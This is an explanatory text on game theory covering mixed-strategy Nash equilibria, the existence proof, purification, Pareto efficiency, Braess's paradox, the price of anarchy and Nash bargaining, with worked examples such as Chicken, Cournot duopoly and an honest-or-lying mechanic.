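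The games have one, three, three and one equilibria, respectively. Harsanyi's *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* gives a new proof that almost all finite games have a finite and odd number of equilibria, so an analyst who has found exactly two should suspect that a third is missing. The exceptions are games with particular ties between payoffs, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with the option of staying out, which has infinitely many equilibria.

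*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) notes that equal payoffs among the strategies a player mixes do not guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose either driver in Chicken can stay at home, in which case both get 5. If each still yields with probability 2/3 and dares otherwise, yielding and daring both have an expected payoff of 4.67. Staying at home gives 5, so the old mix is no longer an equilibrium.

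In a larger game, the analyst has to guess which strategies each player uses, solve the equations that make those strategies equally good for that player, and then check that no probability is negative and no unused strategy gives a higher payoff. If two players have ten strategies each, there are more than a million combinations of used strategies to try, and nobody knows a fast general method.

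Nash and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a larger game together, a three-player poker game in which each hand is a single card, either high or low. They ruled out some of the possible behaviour by dominance, and a larger part by showing that its presence in an equilibrium would lead to a contradiction. This left four probabilities to find, and the indifference equations had exactly one solution. The player who speaks first bets on a high card only about 31% of the time. The player who speaks last, if the other two have passed, bluffs on a low card about 64% of the time. The expected payoffs, in order of speaking, are −0.147, −0.096 and 0.243, so speaking last is a large advantage in this game.

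### Whose payoffs set the odds

In each of these calculations, the row player's payoffs determined the column player's probabilities. This leads to predictions that most people find backwards.

Suppose the row player's payoff from daring alone in Chicken rises from 7 to 8. In the mixed equilibrium, he still yields with probability 2/3, because his probabilities depend on the column player's payoffs, which have not changed. The column player's probability of yielding, *q*, must now satisfy 2 + 4*q* = 8*q*, so it falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The row player's expected payoff falls from 4.67 to 4, although his payoff has risen in one cell and fallen in none.

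Osborne works out a more practical case, in which a customer has to decide whether to believe an expert, such as a car mechanic. Suppose a fifth of the cars brought to the mechanic have a major fault. She can tell a major fault from a minor one, but the owner cannot. She always recommends a major repair for a major fault, but for a minor fault she can either tell the truth or recommend a major repair that she will not carry out. The owner accepts any recommendation of a minor repair. If she recommends a major one, he can accept or look for another solution.

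In an illustrative case, an honest minor repair earns the mechanic 40, while a sham major repair earns her 80 if the owner accepts and nothing if he refuses. She is therefore indifferent between honesty and lying if owners accept half the time. A major repair costs the owner 100. Refusing one costs him 140 if the fault is major and 60 if it is minor, so he is indifferent if half of all major-repair recommendations are genuine. Since a fifth of all faults are major, in equilibrium the mechanic lies about another fifth of all faults, which is one in four of the minor ones.

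Suppose the government requires mechanics to hand over the parts they replace, which makes shams harder and cuts the profit on them from 80 to 50. At first the mechanic has less reason to lie, but if she lied less, owners would trust her more, and lying would become profitable again. In the new equilibrium, owners accept 80% of the time instead of 50%, and she lies exactly as often as before. The rule would end the lying only if it cut the profit on a sham below the 40 she earns honestly, because honesty would then be a dominant strategy.

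The indifference rule works for any number of players. In another of Osborne's examples, several people witness a crime. They each want someone to call the police but would rather not do it themselves. There are pure equilibria in which exactly one person calls, and a custom such as leaving it to the oldest could sustain one of them. Strangers without such a custom have no way to settle who calls, so Osborne finds the equilibrium in which everyone calls with the same probability more convincing.

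Each of *n* witnesses gains *v* if anyone calls and loses *c* by calling. Calling therefore gives *v* − *c* for certain, and not calling gives *v* only if somebody else calls. The expected payoffs are equal when the probability that nobody else calls is *c*/*v*, so each witness calls with probability 1 − (*c*/*v*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The table shows the results for *c* = *v*/4.

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness calls | Chance that anybody calls |
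|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 94% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 14% | 79% |

As the group grows, each witness becomes less likely to call the police. The probability that anyone calls also falls, even though each witness cares as much as before.

### Choosing from a continuous range

A firm deciding how much to produce has too many options for a table, but the method is the same. The analyst writes down each player's best response to every choice the others could make, then finds the combinations in which every player's choice is a best response to the others. Osborne's *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* applies this method to a model of two competing firms that goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot in the 19th century.

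Each firm can make a unit of output for 30, and the price is 120 minus the total output of both. If the firms produce *x* and *y*, the first makes a profit of *x*(120 − *x* − *y*) − 30*x*, or *x*(90 − *x* − *y*). For a fixed *y*, this profit is largest where its slope, 90 − 2*x* − *y*, is zero. The first firm's best response is therefore *x* = (90 − *y*)/2, and the second firm's is *y* = (90 − *x*)/2. Both equations hold only when each firm produces 30. The price is then 60 and each firm earns 900.

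Repeatedly deleting dominated strategies gives the same answer. Producing more than 45 always earns a firm less than producing 45. Once neither firm will exceed 45, producing less than 22.5 is always worse than producing 22.5. That rules out anything above 33.75, then anything below about 28.1, and further rounds narrow the range toward 30.

Osborne compares the result with two benchmarks. A monopolist with the same costs would produce 45 and charge 75, while perfect competition would bring output to 90 and the price down to 30. The two firms' total output and price fall between these. If they shared the monopoly output, each would produce 22.5 and earn 1,012.50. But 22.5 is not a best response to 22.5, because a firm that raised its output to 33.75 would earn about 1,139 and leave the other with about 759. Without a contract, the firms are in much the same position as the two prisoners.

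### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. He published a proof in 1950 and another in 1951, which he thought was a considerable improvement.

The idea is to define a rule that adjusts any profile by moving probability towards strategies that would do better, and then to show that some profile must be left unchanged by the rule. Take any profile *s*. Let *c*ᵢₐ be the probability that player *i* puts on the pure strategy *a*, and let *u*ᵢₐ(*s*) be the payoff player *i* would get by switching to *a*. The gain from *a* is

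*g*ᵢₐ = max(0, *u*ᵢₐ(*s*) − *u*ᵢ(*s*)).

This is zero unless *a* does better than the player's current payoff. The rule adds each strategy's gain to its probability, then divides by the new total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

new *c*ᵢₐ = (*c*ᵢₐ + *g*ᵢₐ) / (1 + *G*ᵢ), where *G*ᵢ is the sum of all player *i*'s gains.

If the row player in Chicken yields with probability 1/2 and the column player with probability 3/4, the row player's payoff is 5.125. Yielding would give 5 and daring 5.25, so the gain from daring is 0.125 and the gain from yielding is zero. The row player's probability of yielding therefore falls to 0.5/1.125, or about 0.44. The column player gets 3.875 and would get 4 from yielding, so their probability of yielding rises from 0.75 to 0.875/1.125, or about 0.78.

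The rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the starting profile makes only a small change in the profile it produces. Nash could therefore apply a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer had proved decades earlier. According to this theorem, if a continuous rule sends each point of a solid shape, such as a square or a ball with its boundary, to a point of the same shape, it leaves at least one point unchanged. For a line segment, the rule's graph is a continuous curve that runs from the left side of a square to the right side without leaving the square. The curve must touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the output equals the input. The mixed profiles of a finite game form such a shape (for Chicken, a square whose sides are the two probabilities of yielding), so the rule leaves at least one profile unchanged.

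It remains to show that any profile the rule leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. A player's current payoff is an average over the pure strategies in use, so at least one of them, say *b*, yields no more than the average. Its gain is therefore zero, and the rule changes its probability from *c*ᵢ_b_ to *c*ᵢ_b_/(1 + *G*ᵢ). If the profile is unchanged, these probabilities are equal, and since *c*ᵢ_b_ is positive, *G*ᵢ must be zero. No pure strategy, and therefore no mixture, would raise the player's payoff. The same argument applies to every player, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, in any equilibrium all the gains are zero, so the rule changes nothing.

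Nash used the same rule to prove that a game that treats its players alike has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same strategy, so the game between the witnesses to the crime must have such an equilibrium.

The theorem guarantees an equilibrium but not a unique one. When two players have exactly opposed interests, having several equilibria causes no problem, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. In Chicken, however, if each driver plays his part in the equilibrium he prefers, neither swerves and they crash.

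The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find an equilibrium, and applying Nash's rule repeatedly may not lead to one. In Matching Pennies, if the row player starts by showing heads half the time and the column player 60% of the time, the figures after three rounds are about 64% and 39%. This is further from the equilibrium than at the start, and the profile keeps spiralling outwards. Holzman, in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, contrasts this lack of a method with games of opposed interests, which linear programming can solve. The difference reflects the proofs, since the theorem for opposed interests needs only linear methods, while Nash's needs topology.

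An equilibrium need not be efficient either, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows.

The theorem also does not cover games with infinitely many pure strategies. Cournot's firms have an equilibrium anyway, but some of these games have none. If two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, there is no equilibrium, because a player who is not sure of winning can improve his chances by naming a higher number.

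### What a mixed strategy can mean

The simplest reading of a mixed strategy is that players deliberately randomise. Poker players bluff at random, governments audit taxpayers at random, and some shops offer random discounts. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, accept such cases but doubt that a mixed equilibrium captures the motive. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, because this affects whether they cheat. In a mixed equilibrium, the authority would be indifferent between auditing everyone and auditing no one, which a real authority certainly is not. A better model might have the authority announce its policy before the taxpayers act, which would be a different game.

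A mixed strategy can also describe a population in which nobody randomises. In the mechanic's case, three quarters of mechanics could always be honest and a quarter always dishonest, while half of owners are trusting and half wary. An owner who picks a mechanic at random faces the same odds as if every mechanic were honest with probability three quarters. Honest and dishonest mechanics earn the same on average, so neither group has a reason to change.

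Osborne and Rubinstein object that this reading needs an account of what keeps the proportions in place. A plausible account for Chicken is that drivers from one large population meet at random and tend to copy whichever action has had the higher payoff. If more than two thirds yield, daring does better and the number who yield falls. If fewer than two thirds yield, yielding does better and the number rises. In the Stag Hunt, the same process moves the population away from the mixed equilibrium. If slightly more than seven eighths of the hunters go for stag, stag does better and still more choose it, and if slightly fewer do, the population drifts towards hare. One would therefore expect to see something like the mixed equilibrium among drivers but not among hunters.

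Mixed equilibria of pure coordination games are similarly fragile. In one example of what Holzman calls a "rather silly" equilibrium, two people approaching each other on a path each step left or right at random and collide half the time.

In Aumann's interpretation, the probabilities describe only what the other players expect. This interpretation doesn't require a large population, but it predicts less. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that it implies only that each player will choose some best response to the shared expectations. In Chicken, both yielding and daring are best responses at the mixed equilibrium, so this version of the theory is consistent with all four outcomes. It also requires an explanation of how the players form these expectations and come to share them.

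### Why an indifferent player would keep to the odds

If the column player in Chicken yields with probability 2/3, the row player's expected payoff is 4.67 whether he yields, dares or mixes the two. He therefore has no reason to yield exactly two thirds of the time. But if he yielded with any other probability and the column player knew it, the column player would stop mixing. In every equilibrium where a player mixes, that player is indifferent among the strategies he mixes, so the equilibrium is not strict.

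The open-access textbook concludes that the only purpose of randomising is to make the other player indifferent. This is odd as a description of motives, since the row player gains nothing from the column player's indifference. Osborne explicitly denies that players choose their odds with this aim. He treats the odds as a consistency condition, meaning they are the only odds at which neither player has a reason to change. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why anyone's behaviour would match them.

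Harsanyi gave the best-known answer in 1973. He argued that the payoffs in a table are never exact, because each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, and only that player knows by how much. Suppose each driver gets a small bonus for daring, which depends on his mood that day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. He knows his own bonus but not the other driver's.

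In equilibrium, each driver dares if his bonus is above some cut-off and yields if it is below. A driver whose bonus equals the cut-off must be indifferent between the two. If *q* is the probability that the other driver yields, it is also the probability that his bonus is below the cut-off. The cut-off is therefore 0.1*q*, and indifference requires 2 + 4*q* = 7*q* + 0.1*q*, which gives *q* = 0.645. If the maximum bonus is 0.01, *q* is 0.664, and *q* approaches 2/3 as the maximum bonus approaches zero.

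Each driver does what he strictly prefers given his mood, without deliberately randomizing, except in the negligible case where his bonus is exactly at the cut-off. To an outsider, he appears to yield about two thirds of the time. This holds whatever the distribution of moods, because the driver at the cut-off must be nearly indifferent in the original game, which happens only when *q* is close to 2/3. Harsanyi showed that almost any mixed equilibrium can arise this way, as the limit of pure equilibria in games with small random disturbances. Game theorists call this purification.

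Osborne and Rubinstein criticise a related idea, that a player's choice depends on factors that do not affect his payoffs, such as what a manager had for breakfast. They object that people usually have reasons for what they do, and that anyone who applies the idea to a real market should say what the hidden factors are. Harsanyi's version avoids the first objection because a driver's mood affects his payoffs, but the second still applies. Purification also assumes that each driver correctly estimates how often the other yields, so it explains why players would keep to the equilibrium probabilities better than how they would reach them.

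*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines Harsanyi's approach with the older idea that people randomise to avoid being predictable. In its model, each player thinks there is some chance that the opponent will find out his mixed strategy, and his estimate of that chance is private. In Matching Pennies, every strategy earns 0 on average against an opponent who shows heads half the time. But if the opponent may discover the player's odds and exploit them, any odds other than one half lose money on average, so the player has a positive reason to choose one half. In almost all two-player games, an equilibrium of this model in which nearly every player has a strict preference can approximate the mixed one.

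The objection is hardest to answer in games where a player can guarantee the equilibrium payoff whatever the other player does. Suppose the row player in Matching Pennies wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and the column player's payoffs stay the same. In equilibrium, the row player still shows heads half the time, the column player shows heads one third of the time, and the row player's expected payoff is 1/3. But the row player can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3 by showing heads one third of the time, whatever the column player does. His equilibrium strategy yields the same expected payoff in equilibrium, but only 0 if the column player always shows tails.

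Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, recall that Harsanyi defended the safe strategy in such games and that Aumann found it hard to see why anyone would play the equilibrium one. They also show that in some games both players do strictly better by playing safe than in any Nash equilibrium. But playing safe has a weakness. In this version of Matching Pennies, the column player's safe strategy is to show heads half the time, and a row player who expected that would average 1 instead of 1/3 by always showing heads.

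## Checking whether an outcome is Pareto efficient

To find out whether the players in a Nash equilibrium could do better together, the analyst has to compare the equilibrium with the game's other outcomes.

One outcome Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome Pareto dominates it. Some authors call this strong or strict efficiency to distinguish it from weak efficiency, which requires only that no other feasible outcome is better for every player. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) gives both definitions. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, treat weak efficiency as a minimal standard of collective rationality.

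Brandenburger and Stuart's example of two firms, each deciding whether to develop a new version of its product, shows the difference between efficiency and weak efficiency. If neither firm innovates, both earn nothing. If only one innovates, it earns $1 and the other still earns nothing. Counting only the firms, it is therefore inefficient for neither to innovate, because one firm could do better without making the other worse off. But that outcome is weakly efficient, because no outcome in the table gives both firms more than zero.

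### Comparing outcomes in pairs

The basic test is to compare every pair of outcomes and cross out any outcome that another dominates. A table with four outcomes has six pairs, but a game with ten players and two strategies each has 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs.

With two players and no ties, the analyst can find the Pareto efficient outcomes more quickly. The analyst lists the outcomes from best to worst for the row player, then works down the list and keeps each outcome that gives the column player more than every outcome above it. Here is the list for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

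| Outcome | Row player | Column player | Column player's best payoff higher up | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row player defects alone | 5 | 0 | – | Yes |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Column player defects alone | 0 | 5 | 3 | Yes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every outcome is efficient except mutual defection, which is the only equilibrium. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* calls this game the most contrasting example of an inefficient equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, only the outcome where both hunt stag is efficient. In Chicken, every outcome except the crash is efficient, and in Matching Pennies all four outcomes are.

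### Lotteries and the frontier

Players who can make an agreement can also agree on a lottery, so a full test has to include lotteries. On a graph with the row player's payoff along the bottom and the column player's up the side, each cell of the table is a point, and the lotteries between two outcomes form the straight line that joins them. All possible lotteries fill the smallest shape without dents that contains every point. The efficient outcomes lie along its upper right edge, called the Pareto frontier, where one player can gain only if the other loses.

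In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the frontier consists of two line segments, one from (0, 5) to (3, 3) and the other from (3, 3) to (5, 0). For every unit the column player gives up, the row player gains 1.5 units along the first segment and two thirds of a unit along the second.

Suppose the payoff from defecting alone rises from 5 to 7. The order of the four payoffs is unchanged, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation still passes the test against each of the other cells. But the players could toss a coin to decide which of them defects while the other cooperates. Each would then have an expected payoff of 3.5, which is more than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is no longer efficient. The frontier is now a single straight line from (0, 7) to (7, 0).

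To exclude such cases, some papers, including *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria*, define a Prisoner's Dilemma with the added condition that the payoff from mutual cooperation must exceed the average of the payoffs from defecting alone and cooperating alone. That average is 2.5 in the original game and 3.5 in the new one.

The players must both be able to see the coin. If they randomise separately and cooperate with the same probability, the best they can do is to each cooperate five sixths of the time, which gives each an average of about 3.08. Both players prefer the coin toss to mutual cooperation before the coin lands, but afterwards the loser gets 0 and would rather have had 3, so the agreement has to bind both players after the toss.

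Allowing lotteries also changes the result for the two firms. If a coin toss decides which firm innovates, each has an expected payoff of $0.50, so the outcome where neither innovates is not even weakly efficient.

The analyst can test a mixed equilibrium by treating its expected payoffs as one more point on the graph. The mixed equilibria of Chicken and the Stag Hunt are both inefficient. In Chicken, each driver expects 4.67, when both could have 6 by yielding. In the Stag Hunt, each hunter expects 7.875, when both could have 9.

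### Efficiency, fairness and the largest total

An efficient outcome can be very unfair. In the prison story, the outcome where one prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years is efficient, because any other outcome would put the free one in prison.

An efficient outcome also need not Pareto dominate an inefficient one. Mutual defection is inefficient and the row player defecting alone is efficient, but moving from the first to the second lowers the column player's payoff by 1. The test rules out inefficient outcomes, but choosing among the efficient ones requires a further principle, such as a theory of bargaining.

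One way to find an efficient outcome is to choose the one with the largest total payoff, which *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* calls the social optimum. It is always efficient, because any outcome that dominated it would have a larger total. However, an efficient outcome doesn't always have the largest total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome where only one player defects is efficient, but its total is 5, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

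Multiplying the row player's payoffs by 10, as in the earlier example, gives him more weight in the total. This changes which outcome has the largest total but not which outcomes are efficient. If one unit for the row player counts as *w* units for the column player, mutual cooperation has the largest total when *w* is between 2/3 and 3/2. Above that range, the total is largest when only the row player defects, and below it, when only the column player does. Mutual defection never has the largest total. More generally, in any finite game where lotteries are allowed, an outcome is efficient exactly when some set of positive weights gives it the largest weighted total. The fact that an outcome is efficient therefore does not determine how much each player should count.

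### Equilibrium and efficiency in every combination

So and Ma note that neither Nash equilibrium nor weak efficiency implies the other. The same holds for Nash equilibrium and full efficiency, and the games already described include all four combinations of having or lacking each property.

| | Efficient | Not efficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | Both hunt stag (Stag Hunt) | Both defect (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
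| **Not an equilibrium** | Both cooperate (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Both dare (Chicken) |

In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. They get 2 and 1 at one event, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they go separately. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* points out that the two Nash equilibria are exactly the two Pareto efficient outcomes, but this is true only of pure strategies. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each person goes to their own favourite event two thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 2/3. This is worse for both than going together to either event.

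In a two-player zero-sum game, every outcome is Pareto efficient, so every equilibrium is too. An outcome that dominated another would give at least one player more and neither player less, so its total payoff would be higher. But every outcome of a zero-sum game has the same total payoff, so none can dominate another. Allowing lotteries over outcomes doesn't change this, because their expected payoffs also add up to that total.

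If players can randomize between outcomes, an outcome can be Pareto inefficient even when two players rank all the outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose the three possible outcomes have payoffs (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). A fair coin toss between the first and the third gives each player an expected payoff of 1.5, which is better for both than (1, 1).

### Why equilibria are usually inefficient

A player choosing a best response ignores how the choice affects the others, except to the extent that the player's own payoff already includes concern for them. This usually leaves room for improvement, as it does for Cournot's two firms. In equilibrium, each produces 30 units and earns 900. If one firm cuts its output to 29, its own profit falls by 1, to 899, and its rival's rises by 30, to 930. If both cut their output to 29, each earns 928.

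The firm loses so little because an output of 30 maximizes its profit, and small changes in output near that maximum hardly affect profit. But 30 is not the output its rival would choose for it, so the same change has a large effect on the rival's profit. Two players in this position can each help the other a lot while giving up very little.

In *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, Dubey (1983; journal version 1986) turned this idea into a theorem about games in which payoffs vary smoothly with the players' strategies. In almost all such games, there are finitely many equilibria, and an equilibrium can be efficient only if at least one player's strategy is at a corner of that player's strategy set. In a finite game, the corners of the set of mixed strategies are the pure strategies, so an equilibrium in which every player mixes is almost always inefficient.

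The equilibrium of Matching Pennies is an exception because it is efficient even though both players mix, but small changes in the payoffs can make it inefficient. In the version where the row player wins 3 when both coins show heads, the equilibrium gives the row player 1/3 and the column player 0. Both do better if the row player shows heads 60% of the time and the column player 40%, which gives them 0.44 and 0.04.

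Corners matter because a player at one may lose a substantial amount from even a small step away. When two hunters both go for stag, each is at a corner, and a hunter who starts to mix in some hare hurts both himself and his partner, so neither can help the other at little loss to himself. An outcome with both players at corners can still be inefficient, as when both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

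Dubey illustrates the theorem with a game in which two players jointly pick a point on a square. One sets the horizontal position and the other the vertical, and each wants the point close to their own target. The players could be two people in an office, one controlling the temperature and the other the lighting. Suppose the targets are (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8). In equilibrium, each player matches the coordinate they control to their own target, so the point is (0.2, 0.8), which is 0.4 from both targets. A point halfway between the targets would be only 0.28 from each. *Inefficiency of smooth market mechanisms* finds a similar tendency toward inefficiency in markets with a finite number of traders.

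The theorem does not show how large the loss is, and the loss can grow with the number of players, as in the many-player Prisoner's Dilemma in *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*. Each player who cooperates loses 1 and gives every other player 2, so with ten players, one player's cooperation gives the others 18 in total. In equilibrium nobody cooperates and each player gets 1, although each would get 18 if everyone cooperated.

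The same chapter models a shared resource, such as a congested road. Anyone who stays away gets 0.1, and if *m* people use the resource, each user gets 1.1 − 0.1*m*. With five users, each gets 0.6. A sixth would get 0.5 by joining, a gain of 0.4, but would reduce the other five users' payoffs by 0.1 each, so the group would lose 0.1 overall. In a group of ten, the total payoff is largest when five people use the resource, but in equilibrium nine or ten do.

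These two kinds of equilibrium differ in efficiency. If all ten people use the resource, each gets 0.1. The outcome with nine users Pareto dominates this, because those nine get 0.2 each and the tenth person still gets 0.1. No other outcome without a lottery Pareto dominates the nine-user equilibrium, because any user who stopped would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. But the nine could draw lots each time for five places. Each would then expect about 0.38 and the tenth person would still get 0.1, so the nine-user equilibrium is inefficient once lotteries are allowed.

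### How often equilibria are inefficient

J. E. Cohen asked in 1998 how often equilibria are inefficient in games whose payoffs are drawn independently at random. *How Often Should One Cooperate?* (Taylor, 2010) gives Cohen's formula for the chance that no other cell of the table dominates a pure equilibrium. The formula implies that with two players and two strategies each, a pure equilibrium is inefficient in one case in nine. The figure is about 20% with three strategies each and approaches about 40% as the number of strategies grows. For any fixed number of players, this limit is below about 63%.

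Taylor finds that equilibria are less likely to be efficient when the players' interests are closer. If both players always get the same payoff, a pure equilibrium is inefficient 25% of the time with two strategies each and 81% of the time with ten. Such games have more equilibria (about five on average with ten strategies each), and only one of them is the best outcome. Even though the players have no conflict, they can get stuck at a mediocre outcome that neither can improve alone.

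If the number of players grows instead and they all have the same number of strategies, the chance that a pure equilibrium is efficient approaches 100%. This is not very encouraging, because it largely reflects how hard it becomes for one outcome to dominate another. In a game with a thousand players, almost any change hurts someone.

Equilibria look less efficient when judged by total payoffs. *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (Quattropani and Scarsini, 2020) studies large games in which each player has two strategies. When every payoff is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, its results imply that players get about 0.67 on average in a pure equilibrium, if one exists, compared with about 0.82 in the best outcome and 0.5 in an outcome picked at random.

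These percentages come from random tables, so they don't estimate how often people waste opportunities in real interactions, but they do show that inefficient equilibria can arise without any special arrangement of payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven reach a similar conclusion about games in which both players would do better by playing safe than in any equilibrium. This property survives small changes in the payoffs, and it can occur whenever one player has at least two strategies and the other at least three.

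### A new road that slows everyone down

The mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding an option can make everyone worse off in equilibrium. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from home to work by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it, and ends with a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order.

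In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If more drivers took one route than the other, those on the busier route would gain by switching.

Now the city opens a link that takes no time to cross, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than a wide road. Every driver therefore takes the first narrow road, the link and the second narrow road. The journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to either old route would need 85 minutes.

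The old pattern is still possible, and it is 15 minutes faster for every driver, so the new equilibrium is inefficient. Each driver who moves to the narrow roads saves a few minutes but slows down thousands of others. *The Price of Anarchy* (Procaccia, 2026) gives a version with 200 travellers, whose journeys lengthen from 30 to 40 minutes.

The link could slightly reduce the average travel time. If 500 drivers used it and the rest split evenly between the old routes, those 500 would take 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of about 64.7 minutes. The drivers could share the benefit by taking turns on the link, but each of the other 3,500 drivers would save time by joining the 500, so the arrangement would not last without tolls or some other incentive.

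### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how inefficient an equilibrium can be. When the payoffs are costs, such as travel times, it is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Quattropani and Scarsini credit Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou with introducing the measure in 1999. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. With Braess's link, there is only one equilibrium travel time, so both ratios are 80 divided by 64.7, or about 1.24.

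The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers choose between two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes *x* hours if a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and each journey lasts an hour.

If only a fraction *x* took the second road, the average time would be *x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1, which equals *x*² − *x* + 1. This is lowest when its slope, 2*x* − 1, is zero, so the best arrangement puts half the drivers on each road. The average is then 3/4 of an hour, and the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. Half the drivers would save half an hour and the other half would lose nothing, so this arrangement also Pareto dominates the equilibrium.

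If each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and every road has a linear delay, no network does worse than this simple one. A linear delay means that a road takes *ax* + *b* minutes when *x* drivers use it, where *a* and *b* are not negative. To prove this, suppose a road carries *f* drivers in equilibrium and *g* in the best arrangement, and let *C* be the total travel time in equilibrium.

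1. Imagine freezing every road's delay at its equilibrium level. Every driver is already on a fastest route at those delays, so no rearrangement could bring the total below *C*.
2. In reality, delays change with traffic. The best arrangement can therefore cost less than its frozen total, and the difference on each road is *g*(*af* + *b*) − *g*(*ag* + *b*), or *ag*(*f* − *g*).
3. The numbers *g* and *f* − *g* add up to *f*, so their product is at most *f*²/4. The saving is therefore at most *af*²/4, which is no more than a quarter of *f*(*af* + *b*), the road's share of *C*.
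4. The best total is therefore at least ¾*C*, and the ratio is at most 4/3.

*Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) gives a bound of 5/2 for finitely many drivers, each of whom can noticeably slow the others. Both bounds are the lowest possible.

*Price of Anarchy* (2014) notes that the limit depends on how delays respond to traffic, not on the shape of the network. If Pigou's second road took *x*¹⁰ hours instead of *x*, it would stay fast until it was nearly full. In equilibrium everyone would still take it and spend an hour, but the lowest possible average would be about 0.28 hours, so the ratio of the two would be about 3.5. The ratio grows without bound as the power increases.

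The ratio adds up different people's costs, so it makes sense only if those costs are comparable. Counting minutes treats a minute as equally important for a commuter and for a patient on the way to hospital. The ratio also needs a meaningful zero. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024) describes a game with two equilibria, worth (1, 2) and (3, 1), and another outcome that gives both players 100. The better equilibrium has an average payoff of 2, so the game's efficiency is 2% by the paper's measure. Adding 100 to every payoff would raise that to 51% without changing either player's preferences. In both versions, each player prefers the third outcome to either equilibrium, which can be checked without comparing one player's payoffs with the other's.

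## Choosing an efficient agreement between two bargainers

Two players who can sign a binding contract have no reason to sign an inefficient one, but they may want very different efficient ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a court to enforce contracts, an efficient contract that both would sign can give the row player a payoff anywhere from 1 to 4.33. According to Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, earlier economists, including Edgeworth and Hicks, thought that theory could not narrow such a range.

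Nash's solution selects a single agreement, the one with the largest product of the two players' gains. A player's gain is their payoff minus what they would get at the disagreement point. Kuhn and colleagues recall that Nash did this work as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics, before he knew that game theory existed.

### What Nash assumed

A bargaining problem consists of the payoff pairs that two players can reach by agreement, including agreements to use a lottery, and the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they get if they don't agree. At least one agreement must be better for both players than disagreement. Nash also assumed that the players are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences.

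A solution is a rule that picks one payoff pair in every such problem. Nash put four conditions on the rule:

1. **Rescaling.** Changing the zero point or the unit of a player's utilities does not change which agreement the rule picks.
2. **Efficiency.** The rule never picks an agreement if another one would be better for both players.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some agreements become unavailable, but the disagreement point and the agreement the rule picked remain, the rule still picks that agreement.
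4. **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same from both sides, both players get the same payoff.

Nash assumes efficiency rather than deriving it. He justifies the assumption by saying that each player wants to maximise his own utility from the bargain. But the players in the prisoner's dilemma want the same and still reach an inefficient outcome, so the condition also assumes that agreements are binding and that the negotiation succeeds.

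### Why only one rule meets the conditions

If both disagreement payoffs are set to zero, each bargainer's payoff is their gain from agreeing. Some feasible agreement has the largest product of the two gains. It is unique because if two different agreements tied, a coin toss between them would give a larger product of expected gains. The proof shows that the rule has to pick this agreement.

1. Choose the players' units so that the agreement gives each of them a gain of 1.
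2. No feasible agreement can now have gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose (3, 0) were feasible. A lottery with a 10% chance of (3, 0) and a 90% chance of (1, 1) would give expected gains of 1.2 and 0.9, whose product is 1.08. That is more than 1, which was supposed to be the largest product. The same argument excludes any other agreement with a total above 2, if the lottery gives it a small enough chance.
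3. Draw a square that contains every feasible agreement, treats the players alike and has one side along the line where gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were feasible, symmetry would require equal gains and efficiency would require them to be as large as possible. The rule would therefore pick (1, 1).
4. Remove from the square everything that is not really feasible. The agreement (1, 1) remains, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule still picks it.
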